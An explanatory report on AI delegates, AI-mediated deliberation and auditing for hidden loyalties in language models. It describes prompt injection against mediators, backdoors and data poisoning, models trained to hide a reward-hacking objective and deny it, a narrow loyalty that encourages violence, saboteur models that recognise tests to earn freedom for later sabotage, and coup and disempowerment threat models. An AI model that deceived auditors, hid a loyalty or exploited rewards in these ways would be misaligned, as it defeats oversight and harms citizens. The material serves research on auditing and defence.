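The researchers described each volunteer in a short text, such as a liberal 26-year-old man with a master's degree who lives in Rio de Janeiro. They added one of the volunteer's choices, such as preferring action against tax evasion to more privatisation. They trained language models further on thousands of these texts to teach them which kinds of people tend to choose which policies. They then gave a model a description of a person and two policies, and asked which policy that person would pick. A more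 personal twin would also receive its owner's earlier choices.

### How well twins predict people

The researchers trained the models on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half. The models predicted about 70 to 77 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They had a short profile of each person in the test but no record of earlier choices, so a twin with more information about its owner might be more accurate. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable.

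Even these models beat the simple rule that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their side. When left-wing volunteers chose Lula's policies, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time, and every model was right at least 80 per cent. The models could also predict choices between two policies of the same candidate, for which the rule makes no prediction.

However, all six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. Three were also slightly more accurate for younger people. The researchers had balanced the training data for these comparisons, so a shortage of conservative volunteers does not explain the gap. Some models also changed their answers when the two policies appeared in the opposite order, so a twin with this fault might vote differently if the ballot listed the options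 in reverse.

The models were more useful for estimating totals from a small sample. Support among 13 randomly chosen volunteers explained about 30 per cent of the variation in the policies' popularity among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 other people raised this to about 75 per cent. The benefit was much smaller when the initial sample was larger. This measure reflects how well the predictions separate popular policies from unpopular ones. It would stay the same if a model understated support for every policy by three percentage points, an error that could change the result of a close vote.

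### How accurate twins can reverse a vote

Suppose 10,000 citizens let their AI twins vote on a measure that 52 per cent of them favour. The twins wrongly predict the votes of 10 per cent of the supporters and 4 per cent of the opponents.

| | Twin votes yes | Twin votes no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 4,680 | 520 | 5,200 |
| Opponents | 192 | 4,608 | 4,800 |
| All citizens | 4,872 | 5,128 | 10,000 |

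The AI twins vote correctly for 9,288 of the 10,000 people, or 93 per cent. But they vote no for 520 of the 5,200 supporters and yes for only 192 of the 4,800 opponents, so recorded support falls from 52 per cent to 48.7 per cent and the measure fails.

Now suppose that much worse twins misread 20 per cent of the voters on each side. The measure loses 1,040 votes and gains 960, so it still passes, with 51.2 per cent support. In a large electorate, errors that are equally common on both sides reduce the winner's lead but do not reverse it, provided the twins do better than guessing.

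High average accuracy therefore does not guarantee a correct result. The difference between the error rates for supporters and opponents matters more, and even a small difference can change the result. If the twins were about 75 per cent accurate, close to the best Brazilian model, misreading 27 per cent of supporters and 23 per cent of opponents would cut reported support from 52 to 49 per cent.

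Such differences could arise from the uneven accuracy found in the Brazilian study. If people without a college education mostly support a measure and graduates mostly oppose it, the supporters' twins will make more mistakes. The same people would also lose votes this way repeatedly, whereas random errors would affect different people each time.

### Where AI delegates already operate

AI delegates have begun to appear in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage money or software through a blockchain. *DAO-AI* (2025) explains that members vote with tokens and programs carry out the result automatically. Low turnout makes these organisations vulnerable to takeover. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, if only 15 per cent of tokens are used in votes, an attacker typically needs about 7.65 per cent of all tokens to control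 the outcome. That figure assumes the attacker buys tokens from members who vote, and an attacker who bought from inactive members would need just over 15 per cent.

Developers have responded with software agents that vote for members who are too busy or confused to do so. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents that would learn from their owners' past actions. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees that low turnout is a problem but argues that people should cast their own votes, with cryptography to protect them from pressure. According to *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, JPMorgan is reportedly replacing human advisers on shareholder votes with an AI system, for client assets worth $7 trillion. None of these cases is a close model for a democracy, because their votes depend on wealth and a dissatisfied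 investor can sell, while a citizen can't easily leave a country whose AI models misjudge their views.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental public website where each user's AI agent interviews its owner, keeps notes and joins debates while the owner is away. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 140 debates. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled one another more than opinions they wrote after interviewing their owners on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649, where 1 means identical). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

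The agents may have given the underlying model's usual answer instead of their owners' views. Only 33 opinions in the comparison came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive, so collecting more information about citizens may not solve the problem. If thousands of voting twins gave the same usual answer, their errors would all favour one side.

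### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

A mediator can also use AI predictions while citizens still cast their own votes. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

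About five people each write a short private answer to a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model writes many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's answer to predict how they would rank the statements by agreement. The system combines these predicted rankings to choose which statements to show the group. Members then rank those statements and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new versions, which the members rank again.

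*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example of how to combine the rankings. The method compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats all the others wins. If no statement does, the method compares chains of victories.

Suppose statement A would lower the voting age for all elections, B would lower it only for local elections, and C would keep it at 18. Two members rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. B beats A by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin. B wins although only one member ranked it first, because the other four each prefer it to their last choice.

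The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, and members preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, the judges saw no significant difference in how well the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

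Groups that deliberated through the machine also became less divided. The gap between the shares of members on the two sides of an issue grew by about eight percentage points, meaning that more people ended up on the same side. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups did not converge in this way when people only read one another's opinions. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, human or AI.

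The researchers also measured how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. On average, 29 per cent of a group was in the minority, and the first statements gave its views a weight of 29 per cent. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36 per cent. Members' own opinions nevertheless moved more often towards the majority than towards the minority.

### Later trials and objections to consensus

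The same team repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the British population. The groups again became less divided over three weekly one-hour sessions, each covering three questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike a typical citizens' assembly, this one had no expert witnesses, and the machine does not check facts, so a group's statement may repeat a false belief that all its members share.

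Governments are still mostly testing such tools. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* examined 50 uses of AI in citizen participation and classed 32 as pilots or one-off projects. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An assembly of volunteers could therefore include too many people who like the technology.

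Some critics object to the aim of finding consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want deliberation to steer people towards consensus, and that a machine that searches for agreement may restrict people's freedom to argue. For example, two tenants and two landlords might all accept a statement that "housing policy should be fair", which settles nothing and may hide a real conflict of interest. The researchers reply that a statement can describe disagreement as well as agreement. But Habermolt's results suggest the problem is real, because the statements agents found most representative were usually less specific about what to do.

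Members of these groups also never talk to one another. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation" for this reason. People can write honestly in private without fear of disapproval, but they lose the chance to build trust face to face. A statement about a new homeless shelter may satisfy everyone in the group and still fail if the neighbours who must live near the shelter have never met.

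### What a slanted mediator could do unseen

A mediator can change the result without altering any votes. If it never shows statement B to the voting-age group, the members have to choose between A and C. The fifth member prefers A, so A wins by three votes to two. Everybody has voted honestly, but the group has approved a policy that most of its members like less than B.

An error in one predicted ranking could have the same effect. If the machine wrongly predicts that the fifth member prefers A to B, A beats both of the others in the simulated election, and the machine may then leave B off the list it shows. Tessler and Evans's paper warns that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. If those people tend to be on one side of an issue, the machine will favour the other side, as in the vote by digital twins.

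In the criticism round, members can correct an omission, for example by writing that the age should fall for local elections only, but one of them has to think of it. A company or ministry that wanted to favour A could use the system prompt to tell the machine to avoid partial reforms, and the members would see only a few reasonable statements. Across 1,000 groups, a slight bias like this could change the overall recommendation without giving any single group reason to complain.

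The Habermas Machine's developers found no significant link between the share of statements that leaned towards one side and the number of group members who moved to that side. This is reassuring about the version they tested, but measuring which side each statement supports can miss an option that every statement leaves out.

AI can also steer a discussion without being asked to. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities. In an experiment with 675 people, groups with an AI facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 or 5.5 percentage points less than groups without one, depending on the facilitator's instructions. Transcripts suggest that facilitators made unusual proposals seem more important by repeating them.

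The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred discussions that included them. Many said the facilitators made discussion more inclusive, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal. The shift against one charity means that participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that a mediator is neutral. However, the analysis of donations was exploratory, and the shift is not evidence of a general political slant.

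Participants can also manipulate the mediator by putting an instruction in their opinion, a technique called prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero tested this in a thesis on language models that wrote each group's statement directly, using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. Groups with evenly balanced or unclear views were the most vulnerable. In nearly all the models, injections favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than injections favouring those of left-wing parties that support independence from the United Kingdom.

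In one small model, an injected text changed the statement's position in 57.9 per cent of cases. A detector caught more than 99 per cent of these texts, but removing them lowered the failure rate only to 47.7 per cent. This suggests that the model was also bad at working out what the majority thought. Further training to count opinions, together with other defences, cut the rate to 20.2 per cent. The defences also changed about 15 per cent of statements when there was no attack. The full Habermas Machine may be harder to manipulate because members vote on its statements, but the thesis did not test it.

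Larger groups make all these problems harder to notice. Five people can compare a statement with everyone's original answers, but this is hard to do with 1,000 people. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had language models summarise 1,000 opinions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, combining the groups' statements ten at a time, and then combining the results. People could check each stage, but a minority's view could disappear at the first one. If 200 people share a view and every group includes two of them, a mediator that drops views held by two people in ten will remove that view from every statement before the second stage.

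### Whether delegation gives people a voice or takes one away

The case for a digital twin is strongest when a person would otherwise have no say. Someone who works nights and cares for a parent may never answer a consultation on bus routes, so officials hear only from people with free evenings. A twin could report that this person needs a bus at five in the morning. The report might contain errors, but without it officials would learn nothing about this person's needs. The OECD also counts failure to use helpful AI as a risk, because consultations can be smaller and less informed without it.

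Delegation is also normal in a democracy. A member of parliament votes for tens of thousands of people, many of whom supported someone else. A twin represents only one person and can change its vote whenever that person has a change of mind. Owners could leave routine matters to their twins and use the time saved on the two or three issues they care about most, and deciding where to focus in this way is itself a form of autonomy.

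Opponents argue that people should vote only after going through a process of forming their views. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, accept AI that translates, summarises and helps people explain themselves, but want people to do the deliberating. In their view, people become better informed and more tolerant of those they disagree with by having to listen and give reasons, which a machine can't do for them. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, in Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024), adds that deliberation between digital twins wouldn't create the social bonds that dialogue does.

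In the British assembly, for example, 39 per cent of members wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country before deliberation, and 51 per cent did afterwards. If perfectly accurate twins had voted before that session, they would have rejected a change that a narrow majority of members supported by the end. Better predictions would not have helped, because the members had not yet formed the opinions they would hold after thinking about the question.

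The assembly spent only about 15 minutes on each question, but many people may spend less time than that preparing for an ordinary vote. A twin's vote might be no worse than one its owner casts after glancing at a leaflet. The greater danger is the long-term "political deskilling" that Gudiño-Rosero warns of, in which people who trust their twins stop learning about the issues. After ten years, an owner may know too little to notice that the twin is still voting based on old opinions.

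An advisory consultation can reasonably include predictions about people who did not reply, as long as it labels them as predictions and officials remain free to seek better evidence. Using predictions in a binding vote needs a stronger justification, because a wrong prediction replaces a person's real choice. Even with advisory use, governments might decide that they no longer need to ask citizens at all, a danger the OECD points out.

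### Comparing safeguards

The most obvious safeguard is to let owners review their twins' votes and veto mistakes. Habermolt's users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, but the rest probably didn't check it.

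If the same share of owners corrected their twins' mistakes in the vote of 10,000 people, reported support would rise only from 48.7 to 49.0 per cent. About 40 per cent of owners would have to make corrections to restore the majority. A stricter rule would count a twin's vote only after its owner had approved it. This would keep owners in control but exclude many of the busy people twins are meant to help. Review may work better during a live discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose showing members their predicted rankings so that members can correct any errors immediately. Such corrections would have saved statement B.

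Random checks require much less work from citizens. After the twins have voted, an election office could pick 1,000 owners at random, ask them to vote themselves and compare their votes with their twins'. It would expect to find that the twins had voted wrongly for 52 supporters and 19 opponents, understating support by about 3.3 points. Adding this to the reported 48.7 per cent gives the correct figure of 52 per cent. The margin of error would be about 1.6 points, compared with about 3.1 for an ordinary poll of 1,000 people.

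Combining twins with random checks could therefore produce a better opinion poll than either would alone. But the losing side in a close vote would have good reason to reject an estimate and demand that people vote. The correction from these checks would also be unreliable if many of the chosen owners did not reply, since they may be the same people whose views the twins get wrong.

Open models address a different problem: control by the supplier. Researchers could keep a copy of the exact model and repeat a vote to check for tampering. Gudiño-Rosero argues that citizens should control the model, code and data behind their twins. A twin that runs on its owner's computer would not have to share its file of the owner's political opinions, which a government could use to monitor its opponents. But an open model can still misread one side more than the other, and attackers can practise attacks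 on their own copy.

The thesis also tests a method that doesn't require collecting citizens' opinions. It builds models of Swiss members of parliament from their public records, then has each party's models draft joint statements. The statements often covered more of a party's internal views than its official communications did, though mainly for parties of the left and centre. They could help voters see disagreements within a party, but they give no extra voice to people the party ignores.

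For joint statements, a group could use several mediators from different suppliers and rank their proposals without knowing which mediator wrote each one. If one mediator left out statement B, another might include it. This fails when all the mediators share a weakness. On Habermolt, agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar to one another as those of the site's own agents. Every model in the test with 1,000 opinions was also worse at representing minorities. Groups should therefore let members add their own statements to the ballot. The fifth member could then propose lowering the voting age for local elections even if every mediator had left it out.

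## Searching a model for a hidden loyalty

A mediator or a digital twin can favour one side by accident, but someone could also build in the favouritism deliberately and train the model to conceal it. Researchers have begun to test whether auditors would find such a hidden loyalty. So far, the results depend mainly on how much of the model and its training data the auditors can see.

### How a loyal model could serve a faction

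The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the most serious version of this worry, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. People who seize power have usually needed help from many soldiers, police officers, civil servants and others, who can refuse. If AI systems do much of this work, the group needs fewer willing people. A head of state might openly order the systems to obey, or someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty before the government adopts it. The model would then pass ordinary tests and work normally until the group needed it.

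Governments already use AI enough that a hidden loyalty could cause smaller abuses. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64 per cent of American federal employees used AI at least several times a week. Suppose an interior ministry uses a model to summarise police reports. Its summaries are accurate for months, but when an official asks whether to permit an opposition rally, the model overstates the risk of violence, and the official bans the rally. Testing the model's accuracy on tax law or road accidents would not reveal this bias.

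### Loyalty, slant and open partisanship

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not told the people who operate, audit or use it.

A hidden loyalty is both deliberate and concealed. An unintended slant is not deliberate, and it tends to appear in ordinary answers, where slant tests can measure it. Banerjee and Aarne regard even a deliberate ideological bias as the least worrying kind of tampering, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. If a model is openly partisan, voters can discount its advice and a ministry can refuse to buy it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones require technical defences.

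Outsiders can find it hard to tell a secret loyalty from an unintended bias. In July 2025, Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If xAI is right, this was not a secret loyalty, though a user who received Musk's opinion as neutral advice was no better off than if it had been.

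The simplest concealed behaviour is a backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. Backdoors are easy to install. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to install one in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a 2025 case in which a lone security researcher planted text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. A broad loyalty, where the model itself looks for chances to help its beneficiary, is much harder to create. *AI Integrity* judged that models still lacked the awareness and independence for it, though they might soon acquire both. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that several conditions must hold at once before a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe. Researchers built the political loyalties that auditors have studied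 so far.

### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known search for a concealed aim. The search was a game in which one group trained a model with a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover what it was.

Marks's group wanted a model with a non-political objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during post-training, even when this made its answers worse. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model first learned from invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores for chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and reminders to vote. Further training rewarded it for exploiting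 all but five of these quirks and for hiding why it did so. The model exploited those five as well, so it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

Three teams could examine the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

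The successful teams combined several methods. They provoked odd behaviour in conversation, searched the training data for its cause, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Suppose an auditor notices chocolate in a recipe for lentil soup. With the training data, the auditor can search for "chocolate", find a document claiming that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain it, and read about other quirks in the same document. Without the data, the auditor has only the recipe and the model itself, which has learned to deny having a motive.

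A comparison of three teams with one is weak evidence by itself, since the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky, but the replication supports the same conclusion. Its researchers gave a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, the same objective and trained it more thoroughly against confessing. The confession rate fell almost to zero, even when the AI system questioning the model had already been told the secret. Asking the original model to complete a passage about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely had worked in 11.4 per cent of attempts, but this failed on the new model. Yet one internal feature became active when the new model added needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so it is unclear whether a team without that knowledge would have understood the feature.

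### A model loyal to one politician

The objective in Anthropic's game affected the model's everyday answers, which gave the auditors evidence to find. A competent plotter would choose a loyalty that rarely affects a model's answers. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to have such a loyalty to a particular politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage that would benefit this politician if a user held extreme views and was already considering it, and otherwise behaved normally.

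Most of the effort went into making the loyalty selective. Some of the roughly 60,000 training conversations taught the models to refuse when the user's views were not extreme or when the act would benefit a different politician. After training, the models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user's views were not extreme, and at most 1 per cent of conversations about another politician.

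Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models, with 30 attempts for each. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never detected it, and neither did those who also knew what kind of user triggered it. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts, and most methods did much worse. An auditor could try every plausible name, but testing 100 politicians with 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination would take 100,000 conversations.

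Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyal conversations with ordinary ones and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying each conversation was in random samples of 100. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125 per cent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. That is enough to start an investigation, but a sample of 100 at the higher rate should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so Haiku gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. The poisoned conversations also encouraged violence, and data that taught a model to exaggerate the risks of opposition rallies would look much less worrying.

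### AI agents as auditors

Skilled human auditors are scarce, and each can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic therefore gave its game to AI agents equipped with interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Agents tended to fixate on their first theory, but when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. If ten agents worked independently, at least one would succeed about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but somebody would still have to recognise the correct theory among ten reports.

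*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Its success rate rose to 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the model under test to continue. These rates are generous because the investigator made ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The average across all tools was 22.2 per cent on the models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

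In this test, tools for looking inside a model did worse than the best ways of talking to it, which seems to contradict the 2025 game. But the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often misused its tools and had no access to the training data. One tool meant to make the models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. A stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools.

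People can also catch what AI auditors miss. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a blind test with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Its overall report identified only one saboteur, but a researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The evidence against the other two saboteurs was in individual conversations and did not show up in the averages. A rare political loyalty would not show up there either. A hidden loyalty would also be harder to find than this sabotage, because the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did.

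### How many tests a rare loyalty takes

Suppose the interior ministry's model shows its loyalty in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and an auditor tests it with random ones. The chance of seeing nothing in a single test is 0.9999, so the chance of seeing nothing in n tests is 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the loyalty at least once, this must fall to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

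The auditor therefore needs about 30,000 tests. If the ministry holds a million conversations a month, the loyalty will affect about 100 of them.

An auditor who targets likely subjects needs far fewer tests. Suppose the loyalty concerns only public gatherings, which make up 1 in 200 of the ministry's conversations, and shows in 1 in 50 of those. It still shows in only 1 in 10,000 conversations overall, but an auditor who asks only about gatherings needs 149 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it (ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3). The advantage depends on having a short list of suspected subjects. Checking ten subjects takes about 1,500 tests, and checking 200 takes about 30,000, as many as random testing.

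The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a loyal answer from its text alone. If software grades the 30,000 answers and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, it will raise about 30 false alarms alongside an average of three real cases. An exaggerated warning about one rally proves little by itself, so the auditor would have to repeat the question with the organising party's name changed and see whether the warning disappears.

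Even that comparison needs an untampered model as a baseline. When Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor was told both the politician and the trigger, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40 per cent of 20 audits. The original version, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an experiment on models that deliberately underperform, reports that attempts to draw out hidden abilities sometimes improved honest models too, so these attempts were also prone to false positives. In politics, a false positive could lead a government to accuse a supplier or a rival party of a non-existent plot.

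### Searching without the trigger

A newer method doesn't require guessing what triggers the behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give a model a little extra training on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour picks it up faster than one that doesn't.

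They tried this on Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. With only 5 per cent of the adjustable numbers free to change, this behaviour reached 64 per cent of the level it reached with all of them free. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. They also used the method to distinguish seven of the *AuditBench* models from a clean one.

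An auditor could adapt this to politics by training a separate copy of a ministry's model to favour each party leader and comparing how fast the copies learn. The auditor would again need a clean model for comparison, because any model might learn to praise a famous leader faster than an obscure one. The model with the Russian loyalty was not among the seven models, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

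Other researchers look for the loyalty in the model's internal activity. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports that such a search ranked the features of planted objectives first in each of six runs. One objective was to promote an invented dessert brand. But the prompts in these runs already triggered the objectives, so the method may be more useful for explaining a suspicious answer than for finding one.

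### Innocent-looking data and models that recognise tests

Training data can pass on a trait that no reader would see in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second model on them. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before.

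This happened when both models came from the same starting model, but largely did not when they came from different ones. Models with the same origin share nearly the same internal numbers, so training one to imitate any of the other's output also pulls it towards the other's traits. Developers often use one model's output to train the next, so a loyalty could pass to a successor even if the data contained no political sentences. Inspecting the content would not reveal this, but an auditor could at least use a record of which model produced the data to decide where to look.

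Models can also behave better when they recognise a test, which *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes as a general weakness of behavioural evaluations. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained produced written reasoning about whether an employee's demand was a test. The reasoning included the possibility that refusing might earn the model trust, and with it more freedom for sabotage later. If the ministry's model recognised nine tests in ten and hid its loyalty in those, the auditor would need about 300,000 random tests instead of 30,000.

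More realistic tests reduce the problem. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code that a model works with in real use. This raised the audits' average score for passing as real use from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but most were still recognisable. A ministry could help by letting auditors replay old requests with the names changed, provided it protected the people mentioned in them.

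Some concealed behaviour also survives safety training, so a developer can't assume that later training has removed a loyalty.

### Who should be able to look

The evidence best supports audits by outsiders with deep access, because the three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded. Companies have reason to resist, since weights are valuable and easy to copy, but auditors could work on the company's premises and take away only their findings. Whom the auditors answer to matters more. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which American intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies. Such testing makes sense against a foreign attacker, but an agency that answers to the president is a poor check on a model's hidden loyalty to the president. A model's auditors need the kind of independence that Albania's prosecutors had in the AKSHI case.

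Records of training data make those auditors much more effective. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers keep auditable records of what data they used and where it came from, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The records would have to cover the output of other models as well as text written by people. In the case of the interior ministry's model, auditors might find that an engineer added 3,000 conversations about public gatherings a week before delivery. Keeping these records costs little compared with training a model, and they remain useful if suspicion arises years later. They can't help if the plotters control the record-keeping from the start.

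Buying from several suppliers limits the damage from any one hidden loyalty and doesn't require access to the models' weights. If three models assess the same rally and only one predicts violence, an official has a reason to investigate. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments do this, and that they get the tools for checking a model from a different source than the model. Those tools can be compromised too, and the paper cites research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. Using separate suppliers also makes subliminal transfer less likely, because their models usually have different starting points. But poisoned public documents could end up in every supplier's training data, and a government that wanted a loyal model could pressure every company that sells to it.

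Employees may notice a hidden loyalty that tests miss. Someone who plants one through a company's own training process may need colleagues to prepare data, approve changes or ignore an odd result. Any of these colleagues could report it if the law protects them from dismissal and trade-secret lawsuits, and if they can go to a body outside both the company and the ministry. Protecting them costs far less than running 300,000 tests, and it works even if the model recognises every test. It fails against an outside attacker whom nobody inside has noticed, or an executive who can act alone. It will also become less effective as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, because fewer people will see enough of the process to become suspicious.

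A model used across government should first have independent auditors with access to its training records, because an insider's report is hard to confirm without them. Protecting insiders is the best addition, since one credible report about public gatherings could let the auditors run 149 targeted tests instead of 30,000 random ones.

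## The argument that many small handovers add up to a loss of control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of a government through a long series of sensible decisions, each of which gives AI a little more of the work people do now. This could happen even if no AI system has a hidden loyalty and nobody is planning a coup. The paper also covers the economy and culture, and warns that the loss could be permanent and might even end in human extinction.

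Small handovers add up quickly. If a government hands AI 10 per cent of its officials' remaining decisions every year, officials will still make 35 per cent of the original decisions after ten years and 12 per cent after 20.

### The steps of the argument

Applied to states, the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments serve citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and need most of them to obey the law willingly.
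2. AI can do much of this work and generate much of the revenue, so governments will need citizens less.
3. Voting and protest will lose force as AI systems advise politicians, interpret laws and help the police predict unrest.
4. States that hold back will fall behind states that don't.
5. Citizens' influence will therefore shrink, even if elections continue and every AI system does what its operator wants.

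### Whether governments serve people because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they depended on them for taxes and military service. Rulers who needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police.

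Countries that live on oil or minerals, which political scientists call rentier states, provide a partial test because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. Low taxes and generous spending seemed to weaken demands for representation, and oil money also paid for stronger security forces.

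Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Many oil states may already have been undemocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and collected far more of the profits. If Andersen and Ross are right, AI revenue will matter most where the state controls it.

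Norway and Botswana are the best-known exceptions. Norway had strong parties, courts and unions before it found oil, and it has remained a democracy. Botswana has relied heavily on diamonds but has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since then. Established institutions can survive a large government income that doesn't come from citizens. But Norway still taxes wages and needs nurses and soldiers, so we can't infer from it what would happen to a democracy that needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their work.

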